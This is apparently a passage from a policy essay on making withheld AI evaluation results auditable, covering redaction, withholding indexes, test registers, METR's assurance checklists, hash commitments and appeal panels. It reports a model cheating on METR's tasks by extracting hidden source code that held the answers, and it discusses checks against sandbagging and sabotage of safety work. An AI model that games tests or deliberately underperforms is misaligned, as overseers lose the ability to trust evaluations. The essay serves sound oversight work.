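A black bar where a developer removed text shows that a fuller version exists and which step of the argument depends on the missing words. Reviewers with both versions can confirm that no cuts are unmarked, as METR did for Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. A bar's width can also leak information. If it leaves room for only one digit before a percent sign, readers can tell that the score was below 10%. Bars of a standard width solve this, as long as a note gives the approximate length of any longer cut.

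A developer can get around redaction marking by deleting a sentence without marking the deletion, by redacting far more than necessary, or by keeping an awkward sentence out of every draft. A reviewer with both the redacted and unredacted versions would catch the first two, but not the third.

An index of withheld items, modeled on American records law, covers whole documents as well as passages. In the early 1970s, the law professor Robert Vaughn asked the US Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused and gave reasons too general for him to dispute. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), a federal appeals court held that the government must itemize what it withholds and justify each part in detail.

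A Vaughn index typically gives the date, author and recipients of each withheld document, a short description, the legal exemption the agency relies on, and an explanation of why it applies. An official swears to the accuracy of the explanations, and the judge can read the documents privately. The agency must also release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt material.

SB 53's duty to describe redactions resembles such an index but covers only text that a developer removes from documents it publishes. A full index for the invented biology test would also list records the developer never meant to publish. One entry might read, "Red-team log, five days in March, 212 pages, written by four biologists, read by the filter team, withheld to prevent misuse until the filter is repaired."

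In the index, the developer admits to having each item and gives a reason for withholding it that somebody could test. A developer can weaken the index by describing a damaging memo as a "technical file" or by grouping 40 documents under one vague reason. The developer can also omit documents by mistake, because an index lists only what a search turned up. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts, and an index based on that search would have missed them too. In court, officials know that a judge may compare the description with the document, and an AI developer's index needs an outside reader with the same power.

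### Registers of planned tests

A test register is a public list in which developers enter each test before they know the result. In medicine, leading journals have generally refused since 2005 to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers publicly registered it before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law also requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on the government website ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing.

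Many sponsors ignore the deadline. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41 percent), and had posted them at all for 2,686 (64 percent). The FDA could have fined sponsors thousands of dollars a day but had not fined anyone. But the register listed a title, a sponsor and a date for each of the 1,523 trials with missing results, so outsiders could count them and ask about them.

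Registration may also lead researchers to report their results more honestly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large government-funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered, only 2 did. Other research practices changed over the same decades, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

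Researchers can also register one outcome and report another. Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the plans the researchers had filed, and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter to the journal. Outsiders could prove these switches because the plans were on file, even though registration had not prevented them.

AI evaluators face similar choices about how to analyse a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating:

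| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer that wanted to look safe could have chosen the first rule after seeing the results, and readers would have had no reason to suspect it. If the developer had registered its rule in advance, readers could at least have checked whether the rule changed.

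A register is easier to cheat in AI than in medicine. A drug company can hardly run a large trial in secret, because it needs hospitals, ethics committees and hundreds of patients. But one engineer can run an AI test in an evening, so a developer could run the test privately, see a reassuring score, and only then register it and run it again.

Registering a test before the model version has finished training makes it much harder for the developer to rehearse the test beforehand. The developer could still rehearse on an earlier version, so the entry should state whether it has. Evaluators inside the company could also compare the register with the company's computing logs and ask about any run without an entry.

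### METR's assurance checklist

A register can reveal that a known test is missing, but not that a developer knows something relevant that never came up in a test. METR's assurance checklist is meant to cover this gap. It lists assumptions that METR wants to rely on, and the developer states whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains its answer.

METR introduced the checklist for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Lucas Sato, writing for METR on the forum LessWrong, explained that METR had redacted the checklist's exact wording from the GPT-5 report, so readers could not judge the questions for themselves. He added that none of the report's redactions had affected METR's conclusions.

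In October 2025 METR published the full text of a similar checklist of ten assumptions that it had given to Anthropic. One is that nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another is that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly at any point in training, and that the monitoring in place should have detected it if it had. The broadest is that Anthropic had no other information that researchers would consider essential for setting an upper limit on the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

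That last item makes the checklist stronger than an index. If a developer leaves a bad result out of a report and then confirms that METR has everything essential, it has made a false statement rather than merely stayed silent.

A developer can still interpret a question narrowly, or give it to an employee who doesn't know the answer. It can also be wrong in good faith, as Anthropic was about the pressure that training had put on its models' written reasoning. As a precaution, METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. METR also sought interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers in an open call on Slack.

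METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of violations of its scaling policy related to sabotage. Such questions are useful because a company that records complaints can easily check the answer, and would struggle to explain a false one as a misunderstanding.

The public usually learns less than the reviewer does. In its evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR summarized the assurances that it had received:

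| What METR assumed | What OpenAI told METR, in summary |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to mislead the evaluation | Nobody had artificially suppressed relevant abilities, and training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
| The model was not much better than existing models at tampering or at deliberately performing badly | The measured abilities fitted the trend in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
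| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically |
| The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work, security or the gathering of evidence at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight |
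| The assumptions behind METR's forecast were reasonable | OpenAI shared confidential information about them |

The last row shows only that a conversation took place. The other four contain claims that a former employee or a later investigation could show to be false. METR said it had not independently verified any of the assurances and had assumed they were true.

Private answers can also make it harder for a reviewer to publish bad news. METR disclosed in June 2026 that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A worrying answer to a private question is non-public information. The two organizations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions. METR still warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

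Three changes would make the answers more useful to outsiders. A named executive could sign them and be personally responsible for any false statement. The reviewer could have the right to publish which assumptions the developer confirmed, even if the explanations stay private. Each answer could also include a date and a model version, because an assurance about one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI gave METR updated answers to an earlier questionnaire when it submitted GPT-5.6 Sol.

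### Refusing to confirm or deny a test

All these devices reveal that a test exists. Occasionally that fact is sensitive, and a developer may want to neither confirm nor deny it, as intelligence agencies do. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a request made to the CIA in 1975. The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi asked for records of the agency's efforts to keep news organisations from reporting on the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA had secretly used to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that it had any such records.

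Refusing to comment protects a secret only if an organisation does it consistently. Suppose journalists ask a developer about 50 possible tests, of which it has run ten. If it truthfully denies running the other 40 and refuses to comment on the ten, it reveals which tests it ran. It would have to refuse to comment on all 50, including the 40 where it has no secret to protect, so readers would learn nothing about any of them.

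A developer could justify withholding a test's entry in a few situations. The test's title might describe an attack method that few people have thought of. An intelligence service might have asked for the test because it knows what a particular group is trying to do. The entry might reveal that an unreleased model exists, though this is mainly a commercial secret, and the developer could delay the entry until release.

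The invented biology test does not qualify, because anyone could guess that a developer tests its models on virology. In most other cases, a broader title is enough. For example, "Biological test, additional pathogen" reveals far less than the pathogen's name. Even for nuclear weapons, where nearly everything else is secret, Anthropic has disclosed that a government agency tests its models.

The appeals court in Phillippi's case required the CIA to explain publicly, in as much detail as possible, why it could not confirm or deny that the records existed. It allowed the judge to examine the more sensitive reasons privately. An AI developer could similarly file its reasons for withholding a finding in a sealed entry with an outside body, which would reject weak reasons and publish the total number of sealed entries once a year. Readers would then notice if the number rose from 2 to 60, without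 learning what the tests were.

### Hash commitments, step by step

A developer can also prove that it has not altered a secret record. It does this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. In the invented biology test, the developer would take these steps:

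1. It saves the finished evaluation record as a file, m.
2. It generates a long random value, r, and stores it with the file.
3. It computes c = H(r ‖ m), where H is the hash function and ‖ means that r and m are joined end to end.
4. It publishes c with the date, somewhere that it cannot edit later, such as an independent timestamping service.
5. Months later, it gives r and m to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the result is c, the developer had this exact file when it published the code.

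For the method to work, nobody should be able to recover the file from c, so that the record stays secret. The developer should also be unable to find a second file that gives the same c, or it could swap the records.

The random value matters when there are few possible results. The invented test has 100 scoring questions, so only 101 scores are possible. If the developer hashed the score alone, anyone with a laptop could hash every number from 0 to 100 in a fraction of a second and see which code matched. With a 256-bit random value r, an attacker would also have to guess r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

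A long document can need the same protection. Suppose the developer publishes a report with the score blacked out, along with a plain hash of the complete version. Because only the score is missing, a reader can fill in each of the 101 possible scores, hash each version, and see which hash matches the published one. The same method could identify a virologist whose name was blacked out, if the reader had a list of likely people.

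The length of r must also be fixed in advance. Suppose the developer hashed a random number ending in 3, followed by an alarming score of 62, so that the combined string ended in 362. If r could have any length, the developer could later claim that r ended in 36 and that the score was a reassuring 2, and the hash would still match.

A developer can commit separately to each part of the record, such as the questions, scores and transcripts, using a new random value for each. A statistician could then check the scores without receiving the answer key.

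### Anthropic's hashes of April 2026

Anthropic used hash commitments on 7 April 2026, when it described the hacking skills of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of its findings. Describing the rest would have helped attackers, so *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives hashes for the undisclosed flaws and exploits it discusses. These include attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

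Anthropic promised to replace each code with a link to the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Anyone could then hash the document and confirm that Anthropic had it in April. A long technical report is hard to guess word for word, so adding a random value before hashing mattered less for Anthropic's documents than it would for a test score.

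Carlini and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the codes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". Until Anthropic publishes the documents, readers know only that it has made a promise specific enough for them to tell if it is broken.

The codes also cover only the flaws that Anthropic chose to mention, so even if every published code checks out, that will not confirm its claim to have found thousands more. That claim rests on a review in which human experts looked at 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them.

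The deadline also has a weakness, because readers cannot see when the 135 days begin. They begin when Anthropic reports a flaw, which it does only after sending the flaw to human experts for checking. Anthropic could solve this by publishing a fixed calendar date next to each code and explaining publicly if it needs more time.

This method works better for software flaws than for most evaluation findings. Once Anthropic publishes an exploit, other people can run it and see whether it works. They can't check an evaluation transcript this way, and a developer could hash an invented transcript as easily as a real one. A reviewer would have to repeat part of the evaluation on the same model version, so the developer should keep that version available.

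A dishonest developer could also publish two codes, one for a report that calls the model safe and one for a report that calls it dangerous, and later reveal whichever report suits it. Tying each code to one entry in the test register would prevent this. If the developer did not release the report matching a code by the promised date, readers would know which test to ask about.

Developers can use a commitment before a test as well as after it. If the developer in the invented test wanted to keep its rule for judging the score private, it could publish a hash of the rule before the test and reveal the rule with the result.

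### What zero-knowledge proofs could add

Somebody eventually has to see the record to check its hash. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove a statement about the record without showing the record to anyone. For example, the developer could prove that the answers in its hashed file match the hashed answer key on 62 of 100 questions. Tobin South and colleagues described in 2024 how such proofs could apply to evaluations of AI models.

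The proof would rule out arithmetic mistakes and invented totals, but it would still be valid if the answer key were wrong. It also could not show that two weeks of elicitation was a serious effort, or that the developer had not discarded an earlier run with a worse result.

A zero-knowledge proof of a test result would not show that the answers came from the model unless it included the model's own computation. For a large model, proving that computation takes far more computing than running the test. A reviewer who can read the file and question the staff would usually learn more for less money. Zero-knowledge proofs are most promising when no outsider may see the material, as with a test based on classified information.

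### What Evaluation Cards ask about missing results

*Evaluation Cards*, published in June 2026, offers a way to expose gaps in a developer's reporting without the developer's help. Reuel and colleagues collect published results and display them in a standard format that marks missing fields but assigns no grades. A non-specialist might read, for example, that the developer has not documented how it prompted the model.

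For the median benchmark, developers and other sources had supplied 10.7 percent of the information that a card can hold. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty on every card. Some plans may still have been registered, since the cards rely heavily on information that software can extract from existing sources, and the software may not have searched everywhere a plan could be published.

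Reuel and colleagues also drafted a longer checklist from a review of 52 papers. Several of its questions concern withheld or unreported results:

- What legal, procedural or strategic constraints limited publication?
- How does the evaluator deal with the risk that unfavourable evaluations stay in a file drawer?
- Did anyone run the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it?
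- Who received the results at each stage between the test and its release?
- Has the evaluator published hashes or other commitments for material that it can't release?
- How will it store unpublished records so that somebody can audit them later?

The question about earlier versions is the most useful, because a developer can easily test six versions and report only the best-behaved. The word "strategic" also matters, because it prompts developers to admit to reasons unrelated to safety. But the checklist is still a draft for experts to debate, and most of these questions have no field on the public cards. Because each card starts from a published result, it can't reveal that an entire test is missing, though it can show that a score lacks details.

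### A model entry

A public register could combine these devices in a short entry for each test. The table shows one entry for the invented biology test and another for the same test if the developer had planned it but never run it.

| Field | Test run, details withheld | Test never run |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 11 January 2027, before the developer finished training this version | 11 January 2027, before the developer finished training this version |
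| Purpose | Find out whether the model can help a biology graduate fix failed virus experiments | The same |
| Model version | Model K, version 2.1 | Model K, version 2.1 |
| Date of test | 1 to 26 March 2027 | None; the developer cancelled it on 9 March 2027 |
| Status | Completed; published in part | Not run on this or any earlier version |
| Published result | 62 percent, against an average of 45 for twelve virologists; release waits for a filter repair | None |
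| Withheld, and on what ground | Questions and answers: misuse, and keeping the test usable. Wording that defeats the filter: misuse. Virologists' individual scores: privacy | Nothing. Reason for cancelling: the experts could not finish checking the answers in time |
| Who has seen it | Questions and answers: the test team and one outside reviewer. Filter wording: nine engineers, the reviewer and two other developers. Individual scores: one statistician | Nobody |
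| Material to the conclusion? | Questions and answers: yes. Filter wording: yes, until the reviewer has checked the repair. Individual scores: no. The reviewer agrees | Yes; the developer has no other evidence about this danger |
| Hash | Full record, 29 March 2027 | Test plan, 11 January 2027 |
| Next review | Filter wording: on repair, or by 30 June 2027. Questions and answers: when the developer retires the test, or by 31 March 2028 | Before release, or by 30 June 2027 |

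An attacker would learn very little from the first entry beyond what the main result already revealed, but a customer would learn that the score depends on an answer key that one outsider has read. If the row on who has seen the material listed only the developer's staff, the customer would know to be more cautious.

The second entry is shorter but may be more embarrassing, because the developer has to admit that it has no evidence about a danger it considered worth testing. That admission keeps readers from assuming that everything went well, but they still have to trust that "none" is true.

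"Not run" therefore needs a strict definition. Otherwise, a developer might stop a test after 60 questions because the model was doing alarmingly well, then claim never to have completed it. The register should count a test as run once anyone has asked the model the first question, and have a separate status for tests that stopped early.

The entry should also stay public after the developer updates it, with the old wording and the date of each change. Otherwise the developer could change "material" to "not material" after a journalist asks about it, without leaving a public record of the change.

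### Appeals and expiry dates

A reader who thinks a developer withheld something without good reason needs somewhere to complain. Under US freedom of information law, an agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request. If it refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency and can then go to court. Nobody has a comparable right to an AI developer's evaluation records.

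Suppose a biosecurity researcher doubts the reason for withholding the instructions that doubled the model's score from 31 to 62 percent. The developer cites misuse, but she suspects it wants to keep a technique from competitors. An appeal to the team that made the decision would probably fail. A panel of outsiders with permission to read the instructions could decide within a month. Besides ordering publication or allowing continued secrecy, the panel could order a summary, correct the stated reason, or let the researcher read the instructions under a confidentiality agreement.

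Experience with government secrets suggests that such a panel would sometimes disagree with the original decision. The United States has had an interagency panel for classification appeals since the 1990s, and in its first two decades it released most of the documents it decided on, at least in part. This shows that officials who classify documents are often more cautious than the officials who review their decisions. It does not mean that most classified documents should be public, because people probably appealed mainly in cases where secrecy looked excessive.

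Appeals should also cover entries marked "not run" or "not material." An employee who remembers the test could then challenge the entry without leaking the result. The panel would need access to the developer's logs to decide who was right.

Expiry dates can end secrecy even when nobody appeals. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classified information required officials, when they first classified a document, to set a date or event that would end its secrecy. If they could not choose an earlier date or event, the normal limit was ten years. A developer could likewise withhold details of a filter weakness until it is repaired or a fixed date arrives, whichever comes first.

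The effect of the expiry date should depend on why the material was withheld. Material withheld for commercial reasons could become public automatically unless the developer gives a new reason. An answer key for virus experiments should not become public automatically. Instead, the developer could no longer decide alone to withhold it, and an outside reviewer would have to approve another period of secrecy. The register would show how many times the reviewer had extended the secrecy.
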